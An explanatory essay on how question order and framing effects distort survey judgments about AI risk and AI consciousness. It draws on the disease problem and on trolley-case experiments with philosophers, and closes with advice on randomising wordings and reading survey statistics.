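# How question order and framing distort judgments about AI risk and AI minds, and how to ask better

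## What order effects and framing effects are and how to detect them

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the questions sound almost alike and both groups came from the same sample.

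When people are asked for a judgment, such as a date, a probability or a moral rating, their answer depends partly on what they believe and partly on how they are asked. An *order effect* is a difference in answers caused by which question or case came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe this pattern in moral dilemmas in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. People who judge case A before case B respond differently to the pair than people who judge B first. A *framing effect* is a difference in answers between two descriptions that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. If 85% of patients survive a treatment, then 15% die, but people rate the treatment more highly when they read the survival figure. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) discuss this standard result in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*.

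### What surveys about AI risk and AI minds try to measure

Surveys about AI risk usually ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human power, sometimes by a stated year. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put such questions to specialists and to superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups then debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

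For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 whether any AI system had subjective experience yet, and when one might. They defined subjective experience for respondents as the ability to experience the world "from a single point of view", including perceptions such as sights and sounds and feelings such as pleasure and pain. They use the term to cover both consciousness and sentience (experience that feels good or bad).

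Nobody can check judgments about AI risk or AI minds against known answers. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how many were wet. A forecast about the coming century has only one outcome to check, and if that outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to check it. Judgments about minds are even harder to check because experts disagree about how to define subjective experience as well as how to detect it, so observing a system that had it might not settle the question. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether people would be able to tell if a system had subjective experience, the median respondent in each group gave a 60% chance that they would.

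A weaker check is to compare the answers people give to equivalent descriptions of the same event. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If one of two peaks looks taller from one point on the road and shorter from another, a traveller knows that at least one impression is wrong without knowing the height of either peak. Similarly, if one description of an event gets a median probability of 5% and an equivalent description gets 0.01%, at least one figure is badly off, and perhaps both are. Tversky and Kahneman were writing about preferences, which, as they admit, have no equivalent of a mountain's true height. The comparison arguably suits forecasts better, because the event will either happen or not.

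Varying a question's wording or order is better at exposing unreliable judgments than at confirming accurate ones. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects in their survey as evidence against the accuracy of its forecasts, even when those forecasts are averaged over many people. Consistent answers would have been much weaker evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because people can share a mistake that persists however the question is worded.

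### The disease problem

The classic demonstration has nothing to do with AI. Tversky and Kahneman handed short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who read that an unusual disease was likely to kill 600 people and that there were two programs to combat it. One group, of 152 people, had this choice:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: one chance in three that all 600 will be saved, and two chances in three that no one will be.

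Another group, of 155, read the same story with these options:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: one chance in three that no one will die, and two chances in three that all 600 will.

Programs A and C are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Programs B and D are also the same gamble. It has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people, so on average it saves 200, as many as the sure program. Someone might reasonably prefer either the sure program or the gamble. It is harder to see why that preference should depend on whether the options are described in terms of lives saved or deaths, but 72% of the first group chose the sure program and only 22% of the second did.

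Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. In the "saved" wording the sure 200 is worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure program wins. In the "die" wording the sure loss of 400 feels like minus 20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels like minus 16.3, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also bends the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.)

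The effect has held up, though it is smaller than it was in 1981. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports a standardized effect size of about 0.6 and cites a similar figure from a data set with over 100,000 participants in 49 countries. That corresponds to a gap of roughly 65% versus 35%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect in professional philosophers too.

### Why the versions have to go out at random

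The design matters as much as the numbers, because randomly assigning people to read one of two wordings makes the groups alike, apart from luck, in age, temperament, what they have read about AI, and anything else that might sway an answer, including things the researcher never thought to measure. A difference in their answers must then come from the wording or from chance, and the researcher can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. In the disease problem, with about 150 people per group, chance would produce a gap wider than about 11 percentage points only one time in twenty if the wording made no difference, and the actual gap was 50 points.

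The same method detects order effects. Half the sample gets question A before question B, and the other half gets B before A, which is called counterbalancing. The researcher then compares the two halves' answers to A. If everyone answers in the same order, even a large order effect will go unnoticed.

Comparing two separate polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because the polls also differ in whom they reached, what respondents had just been thinking about, and when they were run. The date alone can make a large difference. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines even odds of matching humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, although the definition was unchanged. If two organisations had run those surveys with different wordings, a reader might well have attributed the whole thirteen-year shift to the wording.

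Randomised versions can also show that a change in wording makes little difference. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with one additional example of such research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The answers barely differed, so the researchers pooled the two groups. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a large US survey on the moral standing of AI, includes some variations and reversed questions but notes that, for lack of space, the framings were not varied systematically. Its figures might be quite robust to wording, but the survey can't show whether they are.

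Random assignment shows that the wording caused a difference among these respondents, but not which wording, if either, brought out the better answer.

### Different wordings and different questions

A gap between answers to two versions of a question is not always a distortion. Political communication researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, which *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) describes. Equivalence frames present the same information in logically equivalent ways, such as saying that two-thirds of voters support a policy or that one-third oppose it. Emphasis frames stress different aspects of an issue. In an example from Druckman (2001), people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether they hear it described as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

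If people answer differently when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, the shift is clearly a distortion, because they have learned nothing that could justify a different answer. A shift is harder to call a distortion when the wordings emphasize different considerations. Public safety is relevant to whether a rally should go ahead, so someone reminded of it may judge better than before. Likewise, a survey question about AI that opens with new medicines and one that opens with loss of control remind people of different considerations, and a gap between the results shows that those considerations affect their answers. A journalist who reports just one of the two figures as what the public thinks of AI misleads readers.

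Making two wordings equivalent is also harder than it looks, even in the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. David Mandel argued that readers take it to mean *at least* 200, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the two sure programs differ, and it is sensible to choose differently between the versions. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap shrank from 58% versus 26% to 59% versus 43%, but with about 38 people per version, that could easily have been chance. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per version and still found a strong effect when the wording included "exactly".

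That means a simple misreading can't be the whole explanation, but the outcomes left out of the descriptions do matter. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reviews experiments in which researchers filled in or rearranged the descriptions. Depending on the details, the effect grew, vanished or reversed. It reversed, for example, when the sure programs read "400 people will not be saved" and "200 people will not die". Most earlier studies found no effect once both outcomes of every option were spelled out, but in DeKay's own experiment, with 1,697 participants, an effect remained even then. Incomplete descriptions therefore explain part of the gap, though part of it also seems to be framing in the strict sense.

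McKenzie and colleagues raise a more general objection. Two sentences are logically equivalent if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other, but they argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the sentences are also *information equivalent*, meaning that neither tells the listener anything relevant that the other doesn't. Speakers choose their words for reasons, so someone who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy is probably hinting at a view of it, and a listener who picks up the hint has made no error. McKenzie and colleagues add that people often have no exact preference to begin with. For example, a hat may be worth somewhere between $10 and $20 to a buyer without having an exact value within that range. Participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently under different frames.

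The same argument could apply to probabilities. A respondent who thinks the probability is "somewhere between 1% and 10%" can write 2% on one form and 8% on another without contradiction. This seems a fair defence of the respondent, but it does little to defend the published figure, which readers will take as a measurement of belief even though much of it came from how the question was asked.

Some questions only look alike, and the ones behind the 2047 and 2116 forecasts may be an example. Grace and colleagues call the event in the question about tasks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the event in the question about occupations full automation of labor (FAOL). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), discussing an earlier round of the survey, describes the question about jobs as "worded to be logically equivalent" to the one about HLMI. Grace and colleagues are less sure. If an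 occupation is a bundle of tasks, it seems FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after, and a gap of nearly seventy years looks like a framing effect. But only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task".

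More evidence could settle whether such a gap comes from question order, framing, or a real difference between the questions. A researcher could ask the FAOL question without first asking about the four occupations. If the forecasts then moved closer together, some of the gap was an order effect. Giving both questions the same opening assumption would test whether the difference in assumptions contributed. The researcher could also ask respondents what they took the words to mean, or show them both questions together and see whether they keep two different dates. Respondents who keep both dates and can describe a world with HLMI but without FAOL were answering two different questions. If they want to change one of their answers, the framing probably influenced them.

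### Reading the numbers

People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe tend to be lopsided, with many small answers and a few very large ones, so the choice of average matters a great deal. If nine respondents gave 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 80%, the *median* (the middle answer when they are put in order) would be 5%, while the *mean* (the sum divided by nine) would be 16%. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked 1,321 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

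The mean and the median also respond to different changes in the answers. If the person at 80% drops to 20%, the mean falls to about 9% and the median doesn't change. If instead the two people at 5% move to 10%, the median doubles and the mean rises by only about one point. A new wording can therefore seem to have a large effect or almost none, depending on which average the researcher reports. The choice also affects comparisons between groups. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, the median answer was 1% among the researchers they surveyed and 5% among the public, a fivefold difference. The means were 12.47% and 16.26%, a ratio of only about 1.3.

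For yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure is the *percentage-point difference*. If 20% of people agree under one wording and 30% under another, the difference is 10 points. Many papers instead report an *odds ratio*. The odds of agreeing are the share who agree divided by the share who don't. Here the odds are 20/80 (0.25) and 30/70 (about 0.43), so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A rise from 1% to 11% is also 10 points, but its odds ratio is about 12 because the starting share is so small. An odds ratio is easy to misread as "times as likely". In the disease problem the odds ratio is about 9, but the sure program was only a little over three times as popular under the "saved" wording.

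Very small probabilities need to be compared in *orders of magnitude*. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a drop from 5% to 0.5% is one order of magnitude, and a drop from 5% to 0.00005% is five. In percentage points the two drops look nearly the same, 4.5 and just under 5, but the first leaves a risk of one in 200 and the second a risk of one in two million.

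## Whether training in philosophy reduces these effects

Survey designers often put questions about AI risk or AI minds to specialists, partly in the hope that wording and order will sway trained people less. Philosophers are a good group to test this on because they practise noticing when two descriptions are equivalent, and much of this research uses cases from their own journals. The results also matter for their work, since moral philosophers often treat their reactions to imaginary cases as evidence for or against a theory. When experiments showed that order and wording shift lay people's reactions, many philosophers answered with the *expertise defense*, the argument that such biases in lay people do not discredit the judgments of trained philosophers. Researchers can test this defense by giving both groups the same cases.

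### Trolley cases in two orders

The most famous of these cases is the trolley problem. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the boxcar but wrong to push the man.

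Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases like this to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. Some pairs concerned moral luck, where two people drive drunk in the same way but only one kills somebody. Others contrasted doing harm (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person) with failing to help (not offering one's own). The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

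In the trolley cases, order mostly changes judgments about Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) writes in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that people who read Push first say that pushing the man is bad and then rate flipping the switch about as badly. People who read Switch first accept flipping the switch, but that doesn't lead them to accept pushing the man.

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents also judged the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why Switch might be acceptable and Push not. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap widened to 70% versus 28% when the order of the moral luck cases favored the same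 answer. Even among respondents with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, it was 62% versus 29%. Philosophers have debated this doctrine for decades, and all the respondents had read every case before judging it. Schwitzgebel concluded that many of them were choosing principles to fit judgments that the order had already influenced.

The results were more mixed than those figures suggest. Order shifted philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about actions and omissions. Among non-philosophers, it shifted endorsement only of the principle about actions and omissions.

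### The 2015 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to design their follow-up study to give expertise the best chance of reducing these effects. They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, leaving out anyone they had contacted for the first study. Of the people who replied, 497 had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 had graduate degrees in other fields. About a fifth of the philosophers were professors who specialized in ethics.

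Everyone first read Switch and one other boxcar case, in random order. The other case was either Push or a new one called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The victim in Drop is still used as a means, but nobody touches him. Respondents rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

Respondents next read two stories modelled on the disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and in the other, a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. Each respondent read one story worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In both, they chose between a program with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result.

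A random half of the respondents were also told to reflect by weighing arguments on both sides and considering "different ways of describing the case", which comes close to warning them about the manipulation. They then had to wait 15 seconds before each question appeared.

The order effects appeared again. Across the whole sample, respondents gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of neutral to the bad side. The other two cases moved less and in the other direction. Push fell from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. Order also changed how many respondents rated two cases the same. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, and when Push came first, 45% did. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

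The framing effect was large too. In the first story they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was 47 points for the philosophers and 40 for the other academics, a difference well within chance.

Asking people to reflect did not make the order and framing effects any smaller, for philosophers or for others. The instructions did raise the median time spent on the first boxcar case from 49 seconds to 98, and they made people less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% did, compared with 54% of those without the instructions). But a minute and a half is much less time than a philosopher would spend on a case when writing about it.

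Other research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite makes these results less surprising. A 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger found no significant difference in the size of framing effects between kinds of participant. Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to show a framing effect in the disease problem. Philosophers do seem to have some relevant skills, since Livengood and colleagues (2010) found that they did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to have helped them with the nuclear meltdown scenario.

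### How small a difference the study could have detected

If a study finds no difference between philosophers and others, that is informative only if it would probably have noticed one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman calculate that they had a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. (An *interaction* here is a difference between groups in the size of an effect.)

An interaction figure of 1.23 is a larger difference than it sounds. The regressions coded each variable as plus or minus one, so the figure has to be raised to the fourth power to give the gap between the groups. Since 1.23 to the fourth power is about 2.3, the study could reliably detect a framing effect whose odds ratio was 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other. The non-philosophers split 83% to 43%. The study would almost certainly have detected a difference between the groups if the philosophers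 had split 75% to 52%, but it could easily have missed one if they had split 79% to 47%.

"No less subject" is a fair description for framing. The philosophers' framing effect was slightly larger than the non-philosophers', which leaves little room for an undetected advantage. The confidence interval for the interaction runs from 0.93 to 1.2. Converted in the same way, its lower end means that the philosophers' odds ratio could be about a quarter smaller than the non-philosophers', but probably no smaller than that.

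The evidence on order is weaker. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a trend toward order having less effect on whether philosophers rated the two boxcar cases alike, but the p-value was 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the average ratings of the cases showed no such trend. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Combined, the two groups shifted by about 14 points, compared with 21 to 24 points in the whole sample. Philosophers may therefore be somewhat less affected by order, but training in ethics seems an unlikely explanation, because the ethicists shifted much more than the other philosophers.

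### Philosophers who knew the cases

Many of the philosophers had seen the material before. Of the 497, 77% said they were familiar with trolley problems and double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects and loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains), the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. A third knew of earlier experiments on how philosophers respond to trolley problems.

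None of these subgroups showed smaller order or framing effects than the philosophers who made no such claim, and several tended to show larger order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about that tendency because they made eleven such comparisons, and a few were likely to look striking by chance.

The subgroups are also small. Only about 65 philosophers claimed expertise on framing, for example. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between subgroups, the interaction odds ratio had to be 1.3 to 1.5, which means that one subgroup's effect had to be roughly three to five times the other's on the odds-ratio scale. The study could therefore have missed a moderate expert advantage. The expertise was also self-reported, so some of these philosophers may have known less about framing than they thought. Still, the results make it unlikely that familiarity makes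 people immune. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that they found this surprising, and that they are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be much swayed.

### Whether the philosophers were being reasonable

Mandel suggests that people read the numbers in the disease problem as "at least 200" saved and "at least 400" dead. If the philosophers read them that way, their choices would be sensible.

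Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the words mean the same thing wherever a story appears in the questionnaire, so the "at least" reading should produce the same pattern in the second story as in the first. But the pattern differed in the second story, where the odds ratios they report imply that roughly 60% of respondents chose the gamble under *either* wording. People's answers had moved toward those given by people who read the opposite wording first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that experts on framing presumably know the numbers are meant as exact, so they should show a smaller effect if Mandel is right, but they didn't.

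These points are good but not conclusive. Someone who has just chosen a gamble may choose another to be consistent, which could hide the effect of an "at least" reading in the second story. The argument about experts also rests on those small subgroups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other interpretation might make the answers rational.

The defence doesn't apply to the boxcar cases, which have no comparable ambiguity about numbers. Another possible defence of the order effect is that a person might learn something from the first case that bears on the second, but it would be strange for the lesson to depend on which case came first.

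### The result about principles did not replicate

In 2015 the order of the boxcar cases no longer affected philosophers' views on the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 59% of those who read Switch first supported the doctrine, as did 62% of those who read Push or Drop first. This small difference was, if anything, in the opposite direction from the one expected. The confidence interval runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, so it excludes the 16-point effect from 2012. Non-philosophers also differed in the unexpected direction, with 51% support when Switch came first and 58% when Push or Drop did, as they had in the first study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they have no explanation for this.

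Unlike the first study, the second had no cases about moral luck or omissions, placed the disease and nuclear stories before the question about principles, and asked half the sample to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in a condition close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. Of these, 22 of 40 (55%) endorsed the doctrine after one order and 14 of 26 (54%) after the other, but the groups are too small to rule out an effect as large as 16 points.

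One result suggested that cases can still influence principles. Respondents also judged whether harming one person face-to-face to help several others is better or worse than doing so less personally. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop called the personal way morally *better*, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. Philosophers may try harder to make their principles fit the cases they have just judged, which would make them more open to this influence than other people. That would explain the 2012 result, but after the failed replication it is only a conjecture. The order effects on the cases themselves have much better support.

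### Personality and free will

Personality, like order and wording, should be irrelevant to a philosophical judgment. Earlier work had linked extraversion to *compatibilism*, the view that people can act freely even if prior causes determine everything they do. For *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) gave a German sample a questionnaire on extraversion, a description of a deterministic scenario and questions about whether people in it have free will.

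To avoid relying on job titles or self-reports, they also tested participants' knowledge of the free will debate with ten true-or-false statements, such as the false claim that the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. Participants lost a point for each wrong answer. People who scored higher tended to be less compatibilist, though learning about the debate may not have caused the difference. But warmth, one component of extraversion, still predicted compatibilist answers after the researchers controlled for knowledge. It explained about 5% of the variation, roughly what other studies had found in lay people.

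This is weaker evidence against the expertise defense than a randomised experiment would be. Researchers can't assign personalities at random, so warmth may only be correlated with the real cause, such as what a person has read or whom they argue with. The test also measures whether people know the names and terms of the debate, which may have little to do with how well they judge a case. Even philosophy graduate students found it hard, and the 44 who took it averaged 2.9 out of 10.

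The link between extraversion and compatibilism seems to be real but modest. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Cokely, 2019) combined 25 published and unpublished studies with 2,811 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.19, or about 4% of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.22 for emotionally charged cases, such as a murder. It was only 0.09, and not clearly different from zero, for the more abstract question philosophers mostly argue about, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism.

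### Actors and observers

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether people judge a case differently when it is about "you" rather than somebody else. In the well-known example they used, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the rest if a visitor kills one of them. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was a man named Jim.

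Among the undergraduates, 19% thought that they had an obligation to shoot, while 53% thought that Jim did. The philosophers, whom the researchers surveyed at a conference, showed the reverse pattern, with 36% thinking that they had the obligation and only 9% thinking that Jim did. In a version of Switch, 89% of philosophers said that it was permissible for them to throw the switch, and 64% said that it was permissible for "John". *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008) had earlier found the opposite among undergraduates, 65% of whom said that it was permissible for them to throw the switch, compared with 90% who said that it was permissible for another person.

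Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers have the bias too, but in the opposite direction. However, they had only 62 philosophers for the first case and 49 for the second, so each result depended on how six to eight people answered. Chance can also produce a difference that changes direction from one small group to another.

Later evidence is mostly against this effect. Tobia and Stich found it again in a second study, with Chapman, which also reported that a clean smell influenced philosophers' moral judgments. But Cova and colleagues (2018), in a large project to repeat experiments in philosophy, failed to reproduce Nadelhoffer and Feltz's result, which had supplied the undergraduate comparison for the trolley case. A larger experiment then found no effect in moral philosophers or lay people. This effect should probably not be counted among the biases that philosophers share.

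### Five biases in one experiment

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports that larger experiment, a preregistered test of five biases in lay people and moral philosophers. Participants rated how far they agreed with a moral claim about each of five scenarios. Half of them, chosen at random, read versions expected to raise agreement, and the other half read versions expected to lower it.

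One scenario, called Focus, is a trolley problem with a shark. Carl can make noise to draw the shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. In one version, the claim was that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" the five swimmers being saved. In the other, the claim ended with the fisherman being killed. The story includes both outcomes, so the two versions differ only in which one the claim mentions.

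The results for each scenario follow. "Weak" means the effect was statistically significant only on a more lenient test, which looks for a shift in the predicted direction alone.

| Scenario | Bias it was meant to test | Lay people | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Naming the people saved or the person killed | Yes | No |
| Prospect | "Saved" or "die" wording, as in the disease problem | Yes | Yes |
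| Accounting | Treating equal costs differently depending on the mental budget they fall under | Weak | Weak |
| Decoy | An extra option that should make no difference to the choice | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Actor or observer | No | No |

Averaged over all five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat larger among lay people, but the difference was not significant. The Prospect scenario produced the biggest effect, even though it is the one philosophers are most likely to have heard of.

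An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing reliably, so the first row of the table doesn't prove that philosophers resist the wording in Focus. The two groups have to be compared directly. In their preprint *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) report that philosophers were less biased than lay people in Focus and Prospect, with no significant difference in the other three. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them conceded that the advantage in Focus would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the advantage in Prospect would. He still expected the Focus result to replicate.

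The Prospect result differs from that of the 2015 study, where the framing effect was if anything larger among philosophers. The difference might be due to chance or to the format, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked for a choice between two programs, while Horvath and Wiegmann asked for ratings of agreement. Horvath and Wiegmann also presented the scenarios in the same order to everyone and gave each participant either all the raising versions or all the lowering ones, so some of the effect in a later scenario could have carried over from an earlier one.

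Adding irrelevant options can also change judgments of the trolley problem. The philosopher Peter Unger suggested that people would be more willing to push the heavy man if the case included such options. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer tested this on lay people and moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, and overall the added options raised the ratings for pushing. Horvath and Wiegmann count this among the effects researchers have found in moral philosophers.

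They think their results leave room for a more modest expertise defense, in which philosophers could claim to be less biased about particular kinds of case once experiments had shown this. But nobody can tell in advance which cases those will be. Likewise, survey designers who want to know whether a wording affects specialists' answers have to randomise the wording among those specialists, however well trained they are.

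## Choosing between AI researchers, forecasters and the public

Survey designers can't count on training to cancel the effects of wording, and their choice of whom to ask can also change the result. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked several groups of experts to forecast when computers might have subjective experience. On one question about timing, the median answer was 50% among experts in AI research and policy and 35% among experts in philosophy, science and social science. Nobody knows yet which group was closer to the truth. Choosing the people who know most works only if their knowledge improves the judgment the survey is meant to collect.

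### The argument from expertise

Philosophers developed the expertise defense to protect their own judgments. With "AI researchers" in place of "philosophers", the same argument would excuse a survey of specialists from testing its wording. It goes roughly like this:

1. Lay people's judgments shift with order, wording and other things that have no bearing on the truth.
2. Training gives specialists skills that lay people lack.
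3. Those skills protect specialists' judgments from such influences.
4. So experiments on lay people are no reason to distrust specialists.

According to Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Ludwig (2007) compared philosophers to mathematicians, whom nobody distrusts just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinity. Rini also reports that Ludwig and Williamson (2011) both suggested skills philosophers might have, such as noticing that a description is ambiguous or seeing which details of a case matter.

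Weinberg and colleagues (2010) challenged step 3. They looked at how people become experts in other fields and argued that philosophical training probably doesn't provide the right kind of feedback. This seems to me the weak point in the comparison with mathematics, where a proof may well refute a mistaken hunch about infinity. A philosopher may never find out that a hunch about a runaway trolley is mistaken.

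The two sides also disagreed about who had to produce the evidence. Williamson thought the critics did, because they wanted to use data about other people to overturn an established practice, while Weinberg and colleagues thought the defenders did. Survey designers can mostly ignore this dispute, because sending out two wordings costs little more than sending out one.

### What the experiments on philosophers leave open

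Rini argues that the early experiments on philosophers, which seemed to refute step 3, didn't properly test it. Philosophers might have better immediate reactions than other people, or they might have equally shaky reactions but be better at discarding the bad ones. John Rawls used the term *considered judgments* for judgments confident and stable enough to build a theory on, and a quick answer to a trolley case may not be one.

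Rini's main objection is about familiarity. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should already have an answer, and should repeat it whichever case comes first. That would be true even if philosophers had no special skill at judging cases, so an order effect among them needs explaining. Rini considers four explanations:

- Some respondents lacked the training they claimed, or had never studied these cases.
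- Some read too quickly to recognise the cases.
- Some had never settled on an answer, and picked one because the form required it.
- Some had answers that changed from one occasion to the next.

Rini thinks that only unstable answers would threaten the expertise defense, and only if the philosophers didn't know they were unstable. There is some evidence that people do know, since Wright (2010) found that lay people's judgments were less likely to change with the order of the cases when they were confident. Many philosophers also seem to have no firm answer. In a survey that allowed replies such as "leaning toward", only 47.9% simply accepted or rejected switching the trolley.

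Schwitzgebel replied that the doubts about training and attention were weak. He and Cushman had recruited most of their philosophers through department chairs, and the median respondent spent 40 seconds on the first scenario, long enough to read a short paragraph and think about it. He took the other two explanations more seriously. He and Cushman had designed the 2015 study partly in response to a draft of Rini's paper. Order affected philosophers who reported a stable opinion as much as the others, so he concluded that many philosophers' answers are unstable and that they mostly don't realise it.

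This answers much of Rini's objection, but it relies on what philosophers say about themselves, and few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. Rini proposes a stricter test in which researchers would question the same philosophers at two different times, record their confidence, and let them answer "no settled view".

A researcher who has published an estimate of extinction risk from AI will probably repeat it however the question is worded. One who has never thought of a number has to make one up on the spot, and is probably easier to sway. If a survey requires a number from both, the results will mix the two kinds of answer. Asking respondents whether they already had a number in mind would help to separate them.

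### How many judgments change

An order effect doesn't by itself make a judgment worthless. Horne and Livengood pointed out that perception has order effects too, and people still reasonably trust their eyes. Schwitzgebel agreed that what matters is how large and common the effects are.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimates how large framing effects are. She reasons that if 90% of people call an action right under one frame and 20% do under another, a person picked at random has a 70% chance of answering differently under the other frame. Most real differences are much smaller. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When people read first about a buyer who was a stranger and then about one who was a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66% did.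 By her method, order determined the answer for 22% of people.

Across the significant framing effects Demaree-Cotton collected, about 80% of judgments on average would have stayed the same under a different framing. She was responding to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. He had given a 45% chance of error as an example of too much, and the share of judgments that would have changed, roughly 20%, is well below that.

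The 80% figure is probably too generous, because subtracting one percentage from the other gives only the smallest share of people who could have changed their answers. Suppose 60% agree under one wording and 40% under another. It could be that 20% of people would switch from yes to no and nobody else would change. It could also be that 40% would switch from yes to no and 20% from no to yes, so the wording would change 60% of people's answers. An experiment that shows each person only one wording can't distinguish between these possibilities. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such experiments can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They gave the same people both versions and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

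An experiment with accountants shows how much the two measures can differ. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave each accountant one problem worded as gains and another worded as losses. For gains, 42% chose the gamble, compared with 78% for losses, a difference of 36 points. But 51% of the accountants chose differently in the two problems, about 44% in the usual direction, gambling only on the losses problem, and 8% in the opposite direction. One problem was about disease and the other about business, so some accountants might have chosen differently even if both problems had been worded the same way.

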